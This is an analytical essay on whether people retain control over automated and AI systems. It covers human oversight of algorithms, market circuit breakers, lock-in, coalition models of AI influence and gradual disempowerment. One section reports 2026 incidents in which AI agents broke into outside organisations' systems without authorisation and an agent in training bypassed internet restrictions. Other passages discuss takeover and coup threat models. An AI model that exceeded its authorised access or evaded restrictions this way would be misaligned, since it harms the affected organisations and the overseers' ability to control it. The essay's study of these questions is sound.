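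Overruling an algorithm doesn't necessarily improve a decision. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared bail judges with an algorithm in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had picked which cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

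Staff who screen calls about child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at noticing errors. A technical fault sometimes made their software display the wrong risk score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could draw on the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped them notice errors.

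Recruiters may find errors harder to see. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for various jobs, sometimes with recommendations from an AI system that favoured one racial group. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. With severely biased recommendations, they favoured the same group as the AI in up to 90% of cases. The candidates were equally qualified, so each recommendation looked reasonable by itself. The bias showed only across many decisions, so a recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time would not see it.

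Software also schedules, monitors and evaluates employees, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers worked at firms that used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey counted a wide range of tools, some quite simple, so these figures measure how common the software is rather than how often it determines whether someone keeps a job.

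Uber accused several drivers of fraud and closed their accounts, and it said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's part in the decisions was hardly more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. A European Union directive on platform work now requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. It also requires companies to give the people who oversee automated systems the training and authority to override them, and forbids companies from punishing those people for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

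### Why oversight rules fail

Ben Green doubts that such rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some prohibit decisions made only by software, some let officials depart from a recommendation, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people do badly. He thinks the policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews it, and then blame that official for the algorithm's errors.

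The Michigan investigators fit Green's argument, since their presence did not prevent thousands of false findings. The Allegheny staff are a partial exception, but Green's proposal allows for oversight that works. Before relying on human oversight, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the policy assumes, and submit both to public review.

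### What an override rate leaves out

An agency's override rate doesn't by itself show that its staff are in charge, because very different reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose reviewers override 20 of a program's 1,000 outputs, a rate of 2%. If 100 of the outputs were wrong, the reviewers left at least 80 errors uncorrected. If only 10 were wrong, at least 10 of the overrides were mistakes.

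| Reviewers | Wrong outputs | Errors corrected | Correct outputs rejected | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject only errors, but miss most of them | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Reject outputs at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 |
| Find every error, but are too suspicious | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The override rate depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they reject:

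override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

An agency that publishes only the override rate leaves all three quantities unknown. A low rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. If the rate rises, staff may have become more careful or the software may have got worse. The most important quantity for the no-override premise is *c*.

An agency can measure *c* by planting outputs it knows to be wrong in the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they reject. Airports use a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags to see whether screeners notice. The agency should also plant correct outputs to measure *f*, since otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It has to withdraw all the planted outputs before they affect anyone.

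If reviewers reject 10 of 50 planted errors, *c* is about 20%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 11% to 33%. If they also correct 20 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 100 real errors, and about 80 got through. *c* will look too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if reviewers work more carefully than usual because they know a test is under way.

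In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with a language model's recommendations. All the doctors had received training in using AI. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half. They were free to reject the bad advice, but the lower score suggests that some of them followed it.

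Reviewers can't reject an output that never reaches them, so a CV filter needs a different version of the test. An employer could submit 100 invented applications that its recruiters have judged strong. If the filter rejects 30 and no recruiter retrieves any of them, *c* is zero for those errors.

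## Whether people can stop the systems or do without them

People in Michigan and Australia struggled to overturn individual benefit decisions, but officials in both places could still withdraw the whole system. According to the no-way-back premise, people can no longer withdraw the systems that run society.

Getting rid of a system can require three things. Somebody has to notice in time that it needs switching off and be able to do it. People also have to be able to cope without it. A hospital can unplug its drug-dispensing software in a second, but patients will suffer if no nurse remembers the paper procedure. And if no person or company can end a practice alone, enough of them have to act together. A teenager can delete an app that all her classmates use, but she will miss whatever they arrange on it.

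### The dependence argument

The best-known argument that people will lose these abilities comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Bill Joy's. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and made it famous by quoting it in his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He considered Kaczynski criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

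The passage starts from the assumption that machines can do everything better than people. People then let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without knowingly handing over power and without the machines seizing it. Meanwhile, society becomes so complex that people are incapable of making the decisions that keep it running. They could still turn the machines off, but doing so "would amount to suicide", so they have no practical choice but to accept what the machines decide.

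Joy took the passage seriously because complex systems often have consequences that nobody intended. His example was the overuse of antibiotics, which led to resistant bacteria. He raised his worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. If people do get used to a system, they have less reason to maintain an alternative.

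Stuart Russell told NDTV that people who hand over mental work to AI get less practice at it, so their abilities decline and they depend on AI more. He calls this a "vicious cycle" and says it leads in only one direction.

Sensible budgeting can also make people dependent on a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital group would lose $100 million if it suddenly had to drop its scheduling software, but only $10 million if its staff still knew how to schedule by hand. Training to keep them in practice costs $2 million a year. That is worth paying if the chance of having to drop the software in a given year is above about 2.2%, because 2.2% of the $90 million saved is about $2 million. A manager who puts the chance at 1% will reasonably cancel the training, and dropping the software would then cost the group $100 million instead of $10 million.

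The process in the same example can also be reversed, because the group could resume the training or a regulator could require it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point, that independent backups, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over can make a system easier to stop. Michigan trained staff to make fraud decisions again after two years of automation. This was easier than it would be after twenty, when nobody who had done the job before would still work there. The argument plausibly explains how people could lose the ability to do without AI, but it doesn't show that they have lost it. Equally, getting through a day-long outage like Microsoft's is little evidence that an organisation could manage for a year.

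### Stopping a market that moves too fast

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 tested whether people could stop programs that act much faster than they do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010), one firm's sale of $4.1 billion in E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, set off a cascade of selling among high-speed trading programs. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the firm sold about 35,000 of the contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m.

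At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price steadied and began to recover, although the firm's program kept selling until 2:51. In the wider market, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices more than 60% away from the securities' recent values, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

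Drum (2010), in *What Caused the Flash Crash?*, found it "kinda scary" that trading no longer happened at human speed. No person could have judged when to impose a five-second pause, but people had written the rule for the pause in advance, and the software applied it.

A second rule, meant to stop trading across the whole market, was not triggered that day because it required the Dow Jones index to fall 10%, and the index fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the drop came after 2:30 p.m., when that trigger no longer applied. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2022) describes how regulators revised the rule in 2012.

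| | Rule in May 2010 | Revised rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index | Dow Jones | S&P 500 |
| Falls that trigger a halt | 10%, 20% and 30% | 7%, 13% and 20% |
| Length of the first halt | 30 or 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Latest time for the first halt | 2:30 p.m. | 3:25 p.m. |
| Trigger levels recalculated | every quarter | every day |

Exchanges also began to pause trading in individual shares after sharp price moves. They later replaced these pauses with a system of price limits known as "limit up-limit down", according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

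The revised market-wide rule first stopped trading in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days. Each halt covered more than 9,000 securities. A few thousand options trades still went through after the halts began, but exchanges cancelled them. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC judged the evidence for this "not conclusive" but saw no sign that the halts had done harm. The first halt under an older version of the rule, in October 1997, also suggests caution, because prices fell again after the half-hour break until they reached the next trigger.

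People have therefore regained the ability to interrupt automated trading, though perhaps not to make it less volatile. Exchanges also had to act together, because if only one had stopped trading, orders would have moved to its competitors. But a 15-minute halt causes little disruption, and banning automated trading for a year would be a much harder test of whether markets can do without it.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

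In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, without anyone's authorisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three real organisations without authorisation during security tests, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

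Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had moved to contain the agents, paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external security tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

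In September, an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

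By late September, CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) was citing the mathematician Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that intelligent machines might one day take control. The incidents are serious evidence that AI agents sometimes act without authorisation, but not that they rule anything. METR thought that the July attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the agents' test was scored, and breaking into a company's systems doesn't give the intruder power over its business, let alone over a society. The companies could also still stop the agents' training, and they did so.

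The incidents are less reassuring about whether people will notice a problem in time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. By then, switching them off could at most prevent another attack. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an off switch helps only if people detect the danger in time, can find the parts responsible, and can stop them without causing greater harm.

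### Leaving a feed and retiring a model

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling, meaning that it doesn't select posts using personal data about the user. This version need not be chronological. For instance, a platform could show everyone in a country the same popular videos.

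The law does not require platforms to publish how many people choose this option, so the number is largely unknown. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of participants already used the chronological feed when they joined. But they were active American users of one platform, and the share may be far lower among Europeans on Facebook or TikTok.

Even people who want to leave the profiled feed may find it inconvenient to do so. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled in favour of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to that feed, and ordered Meta to preserve users' choices. Low use of the alternative could therefore mean that most users like the profiled feed, that they don't know they can leave it, or that the platform has made leaving tiresome. Only the last two would suggest that people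 are stuck. Leaving also may not undo the feed's earlier effects, since people keep following the accounts they found through it.

OpenAI had more trouble withdrawing a model than most users have leaving a social media feed. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored access for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

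Users' attachment to the model delayed its withdrawal by about six months. The withdrawal mostly affected a small group, though 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI could have switched the model off at any time but waited because customers objected. This is an ordinary way for customers to influence a company, and it required no plan by the model. Still, a model that people grow fond of will tend to stay in service longer, just as Butler thought useful machines would survive. If a company found that a popular assistant was harming some users, other users' attachment to it could make the company slower to act.

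### How people get locked in

People may want to stop using a system but stay because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this among university students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. Many would have preferred that TikTok did not exist, even though they could delete it at any time.

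Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes how AI assistants could create a similar trap at work. A person can delegate, by accepting the assistant's output with little scrutiny, or check the output before using it. Delegating saves time. Once most colleagues delegate, careful workers look slow and feel pressure to stop checking. Undetected errors then spread, and people become worse at finding them. Hila gives the benefit of delegating as

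U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* is the quality of their results, *C* is the effort involved, and *r* is the gain from working in the same way as others. The last term comes from the economist Brian Arthur, who used it to explain why an inferior technology can win once enough people have adopted it. Hila adds that the quality of the results declines when delegation becomes very common.

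Invented numbers show how the trap works. Let *n* now stand for the share of people who delegate. Suppose that delegating takes one unit of effort, that its quality is 8 − 4*n*, and that *r* is 4. The benefit of delegating is then always 8, because the loss of quality cancels the gain from doing as others do. Suppose that checking takes two units of effort and has a quality of 14, so its benefit is 14 plus 4 times the share of people who check.

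| Share who delegate | Benefit of delegating | Benefit of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8 | 11 |
| 50% | 8 | 9 |
| 75% | 8 | 8 |
| 100% | 8 | 7 |

If everyone checks, each person gets 11 and has no reason to change. If everyone delegates, each gets only 8, but a person who starts checking alone gets 7. The group therefore keeps delegating, although every member would be better off if all of them checked. If more than a quarter of them start checking at the same time, they will do better than those who still delegate, and the rest will have a reason to join them.

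Escape is harder if people do better by delegating whatever others do, just as the two competing platforms did better by rewarding outrage. Hila treats this case as central. A single joint decision wouldn't last in this case, so the group would need lasting rules, such as audits, penalties or a duty to show where information came from. Hila also expects some people to keep checking because they care about understanding their work, and thinks that open discussion among colleagues can create obligations to use AI responsibly. Lock-in could also break down by itself if errors became common enough. The paper is a theoretical model without data, so it shows how lock-in might arise but not how often it does.

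### Whether AI companies can slow down

The best evidence for the no-way-back premise comes from the companies that build AI. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The AI company employees Lane cites made a similar point later, when they asked for government checks.

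In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to doing only the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). If the heads of the leading companies want to slow down but can't do so alone, that raises the question of who or what is in control.

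OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer without waiting for an agreement, so a company can slow down alone. But it may not be able to do so for long enough to make AI development safer overall, because its competitors could overtake it. Some leaders also did not want a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that one was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If AI development continues partly because some people want it to, its continuation doesn't prove that people can't stop it.

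To distinguish control by AI from a failure to coordinate, suppose every company and government agreed to stop training more capable systems. If existing AI systems found ways to continue the training, that would be strong evidence that they were in control. If the training stopped, then people had failed to stop it earlier because they disagreed and feared falling behind. The pauses in 2026 fit a failure to coordinate better, though they were short and each involved only one company. On this evidence, competition between AI companies supports the view that nobody is in control much more than the view that AI is.

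The two cases need different remedies, though the difference may seem small to someone outside the industry, who can't stop the development in either case. Butler would probably have called both servitude. A treaty with inspections can reassure companies and governments that their rivals have stopped too, as the trading halts did for exchanges. It would do much less against AI systems that were able and willing to resist.

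### Low influence and permanent loss

Some people who say that there is no way back mean that people have little influence now, while others mean that they will never regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki separate these claims using two quantities. The first is people's effective influence at a given time, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The second is the probability that people will avoid losing that influence permanently, given that some hazardous process has begun:

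Q = P(no permanent loss | hazardous process)

People can have little influence now but good prospects of control later, or the reverse. A patient under general anaesthetic has no influence over the operation but will almost certainly regain control of her life within hours. A farmer who has irrevocably agreed to give up his land next year can still decide everything that happens on it today. A survey showing that people have little say over AI would therefore measure only their present influence. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either present influence or future prospects, and they say that their scale of influence has no agreed units.

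They also argue that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove that a loss is permanent. Anyone who claims it is permanent must explain why every realistic way to recover would remain unavailable. For AI, that would mean explaining why people could not retrain staff, build a replacement, change the law or reach an agreement between governments, even over decades. None of the cases above comes close to showing this.

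Permanent loss of control is a demanding standard, and people could suffer badly long before it was met. A country that needed fifteen years to replace its AI systems would not have lost control for ever, but many of its citizens would not live to see the change. It is more useful to ask how long it would take to stop relying on a system, and how much harm and expense that would involve, than whether the loss is permanent.

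Organisations could test whether they can do without a system by switching it off for a short time. A hospital group, for example, could run one of its hospitals without its scheduling software for a week each year. It would warn staff beforehand and keep the software ready in case patients were in danger. It would also record delays, mistakes and extra spending. If these rose every year, the group would be growing more dependent on the software, and it could act before giving the software up became too difficult.

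## Measuring control across a whole society

A finding that nobody checks a city's benefits software, or that a hospital can't manage without its scheduling program, would apply to only one system in one place. The scope premise requires such findings from many institutions, and counting them isn't enough.

Suppose three committees, each with three members, govern a small town. Each committee decides by majority, and the town does what at least two committees support. Four AI systems could run the town if two sat on one committee and two on another. Five could fail to run it if three filled one committee and the other two sat on separate committees, where people would outvote them. The four systems would also have to vote the same way. If the two on each committee came from rival companies and kept voting against each other, the one person on that committee would cast the deciding vote.

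### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) examines who can settle a decision, which matters more than how many seats AI holds. Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement settles an outcome whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any four members are decisive, but they would still be decisive if one of them left. Only groups of three are minimal, and there are ten such groups.

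Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions (roughly, how many there are and what each can settle), the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people can lose influence. An organisation can remove people from a decision, which they call human disenfranchisement, or give AI systems a share in it, which they call AI enfranchisement. The third way is agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

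The table applies this to the committee of five.

| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Size of each | All human | Mixed | All AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Three people, two seats abolished | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing people with AI systems doesn't change the number or size of the minimal coalitions, so the replacement can be detected only from their membership. With two AI systems on the committee, people can still decide alone, but only if all three agree. With three, the AI systems can decide alone and the people can't. Abolishing two seats instead leaves every coalition human but makes the coalitions fewer and smaller, so two people can make decisions that used to require three.

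The table treats each AI system as a separate voter, which could be misleading if they are copies of one model. Suppose two copies always vote alike and the three people decide by tossing coins. The copies are on the winning side seven times out of eight, losing only when all three people oppose them. If all five members tossed coins independently, each would be on the winning side 11 times out of 16. Three copies that always vote alike would win every time, so they would in effect be the committee's only minimal coalition.

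For Moon and Boudreaux, the end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. They treat reaching it as irreversible and suggest monitoring how far away it is. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from it. The AI systems might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. These predictions are reasonable, but they are about AI systems and institutions, so counting coalitions can't establish them.

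### Choosing the order and the options

Of the three routes, agenda control is the hardest to see, because voters keep all their votes. Suppose three councillors have money for one new building and rank the options as follows.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dora | clinic | library | pool |
| Emil | library | pool | clinic |
| Faye | pool | clinic | library |

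Two of the three prefer the clinic to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the clinic, so the majority's preferences form a circle. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which two it starts with.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic or library | clinic | clinic or pool | pool |
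| Library or pool | library | library or clinic | clinic |
| Pool or clinic | pool | pool or library | library |

Whichever option enters last wins, so anyone who sets the order can pick the winner without casting a vote.

Councillors who foresee this can vote tactically. If the first vote is between the clinic and the library, Dora knows that the clinic would then lose to the pool, her last choice. She can vote for the library instead, and it will win. But whoever sets the order can plan for tactical voters too. To get the pool, they would put the library against the pool first. Emil would see that the library would then lose to the clinic, his last choice, and would vote for the pool.

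This power exists only when there is a circle, and circles may be uncommon. If three voters each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations produce one. Leaving an option out works more often. Suppose Faye changes her mind and prefers the library to the clinic. The library now beats both alternatives, so it wins whatever the order of the votes. But if the software that draws up the list drops the library, the council builds the pool, and the councillors may never learn that they could have had a library. Boudreaux is referring to this form of agenda control when he says that the options an AI excludes are "just not there anymore".

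Some government software could do this. The Internal Revenue Service uses AI to help select tax audits, according to a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. Tax officials may judge each audit freely, but software has helped choose the cases. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration, says AI tools also categorise the public's comments on proposed rules. An official who reads a summary of 50,000 comments won't notice an argument that the software filed under the wrong heading.

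Neither source shows that the software changed or favoured any outcome. An agency could test for this by giving some officials the full set of options for a random sample of cases and comparing their decisions with those of officials who saw the shortened list. If the decisions were the same, the software would have saved time without reducing the officials' power.

### A jury, a dictator and a committee on paper

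The formal end state includes some institutions that nobody would call a takeover. A jury of twelve that must reach a unanimous verdict has one minimal decisive coalition, all twelve jurors, because no smaller group can settle a verdict. This coalition decides every verdict, yet each juror has a veto. A country whose dictator decides everything also has one minimal decisive coalition, the dictator alone. Both have the same number of minimal coalitions, so anyone using the model also has to check the coalition's size, and then who is in it to learn whether the dictator is human.

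Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any voting rule that always produces a consistent ranking and meets a few reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* presents this as one of several results showing that there is no perfect way to combine preferences. Majority voting avoids a dictator but can produce circular rankings like the council's.

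AI could also help a human become a dictator. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, will use advanced AI to seize power. It considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. A general with obedient robots needs fewer human allies than one with soldiers. In the model, the minimal coalitions would shrink but remain entirely human. This would be a catastrophe for everyone else, but it would support the claim that people rule through algorithms and count against the claim that AI rules.

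Similarly, labeling a coalition's members "AI" doesn't establish who controls the coalition. If one company writes the instructions for all three AI systems on the committee, the company may hold the majority, rather than the systems. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics can't distinguish these cases, so the tests of whose aims a system serves are still needed.

Measuring control also requires establishing who is decisive in real institutions, where the written rules can be a poor guide. In the SCHUFA case, an analyst following the rules would list the bank's staff as a decisive coalition, but looking at how loans were actually decided might lead them to list the credit score. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions for government, military and infrastructure decisions, though a token sign-off could satisfy such a rule.

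Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system handles. An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs were wrong. Review time may be more informative, because an official who has ten seconds for a forty-page file can't be checking it, even if the rules require it. But shorter reviews might also mean that the cases have become easier. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model would affect human decision-making in different settings.

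The phrase "all choices" also has to include the choice of rules. Three AI systems with a majority on a licensing committee can decide every licence application, but the council that created the committee can abolish it. Control of many separate committees therefore amounts to control of a society only if no higher body can take the decisions back. An analyst could represent this in the model by treating the power to change the rules as one more decision and identifying who is decisive for it.

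Other measures are based on people's abilities instead of votes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, and proposes that an AI system should try to increase that power and share it fairly. It does not investigate people's ability to affect one another's power, which is much of politics. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how the human influence they measure is divided among people, so a high score might describe a democracy or a capable ruling family. They also point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives and rules. A parliament would not lose power just by delegating most of its paperwork to software.

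### How institutions could stop needing people

Moon and Boudreaux describe what a loss of influence looks like, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how it might happen across a whole society without any AI plotting to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly for long. A government whose population starves, for example, soon runs short of taxpayers and soldiers.

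If AI does the work instead, that need weakens. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit compares future states that rely on AI to today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they don't depend on most of their citizens for tax revenue. The article also imagines a hammer manufacturer whose owner likes his workers and wants to keep them. A competitor switches to robots and sells cheaper hammers, so the owner must do the same or close.

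Kulveit and colleagues think that losing human control of one institution could weaken control of others, even though institutions might be expected to keep each other in check. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. This protects people from poverty, but it also makes them easier for the state to ignore, because the state no longer depends on their taxes and they now depend on its payments. Assessing each institution separately could therefore understate the danger when testing the scope premise.

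Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. Either would be a change from the present. In early 2025 they judged that individual humans' decisions and actions still guided most economic activity. Their argument is about where current incentives lead, so it doesn't support the claim that AI has already taken control.

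### The economy's figures

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for detecting the process in each area. For the economy, they begin with labour's share of output, the percentage that goes to workers as pay, for which good data exist. Labour's share of US business output outside farming fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

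Most of the fall happened too early to be the start of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though it looks similar. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). The official index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that it averaged about 56.5% in 2017. Roughly two-thirds of the decline had happened by then, five years before ChatGPT appeared. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and the move of manufacturing abroad, with automation and potentially AI contributing more recently.

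The share fell by nearly one percentage point in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and AI may have contributed. But revisions are large compared with such changes. The Bureau first estimated the second-quarter share at 52.9% and then at 52.8%, both below the "record" low of 53.0% that followed. By November, the index implied a second-quarter share of about 53.4%.

The labour share can also mislead when the figures are exact. Money that doesn't go to workers goes largely to the owners of companies, who are people or organisations of people, so a fall in the share is evidence that workers are losing economic power, but not that AI is gaining it. The share also wouldn't change if AI systems took over a company's main decisions while it kept all its staff on full pay.

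Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. Conventional national accounts would record an AI system's earnings as its owner's income, so statisticians would need a rule for dividing the credit. If an accountant uses an AI assistant to prepare twice as many tax returns, they have to decide how much of her fee to attribute to the assistant. They would need a similar rule to measure spending that no person supervises, because a manager may set an AI agent's budget without seeing any of its purchases.

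They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. The OECD's survey of managers doesn't measure this, because it counts firms that use software to manage staff. Restricting the measure to major decisions is essential. Suppose a manufacturer's software places 9,999 orders for screws in a month and its board makes one decision, to close a factory. AI made 99.99% of the decisions, but not the one that mattered most to the town. Weighting decisions by the money involved would help, but a decision that involves little money, such as whom to appoint as chief executive, can determine many expensive ones.

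### Culture and the state

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content comes from people and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index based on similar ideas. The index is a weighted average of four scores, which cover who produces popular works, who selects what others see, how much people deal with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse the results are.

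An average can hide the score that matters most. If the four scores have equal weight, a country that gets 0.9 for production, 0.1 for selection, 0.9 for participation and 0.7 for diversity has an index of 0.65, the same as a country that scores 0.65 on everything. But in the first country, software chooses nearly everything people see. The proposal also lets each jurisdiction adjust the weights to its own priorities, so two countries' totals may not be comparable.

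The selection score has the same problem as the count of corporate decisions, because it gives each of the billions of tiny choices a feed makes every day the same weight as a newspaper editor's choice of front page. By that count, software has made almost all the selections on large platforms for years, yet the experiments on feeds found mostly small effects on opinion.

Sharma and colleagues provide some data on dependence in relationships with AI, but they chose to study individuals because that was feasible. Their rates don't measure a country's culture, since a user who talks to Claude every evening may still get her political views from her sister.

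The suggested political indicators are the complexity of laws, the use of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces, and how well democratic mechanisms still work. Laws are public, so anyone can measure their length and sentence structure. But long tax codes existed before anyone used AI to draft them, and an AI assistant might help citizens understand a difficult law.

The US government publishes inventories of its uses of AI, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* draws on those from 2023 to 2025. An inventory can show that adoption is spreading, but a program that transcribes meetings and one that helps choose whom to audit can each take up one line. To find out who really decides whom to audit, a researcher would have to follow cases through the audit program and see what officials did with its output.

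Secrecy makes control harder to measure in security. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment in military systems. It warns that people might cede authority through changes too subtle to notice at the time, and suggests following the same systems over years.

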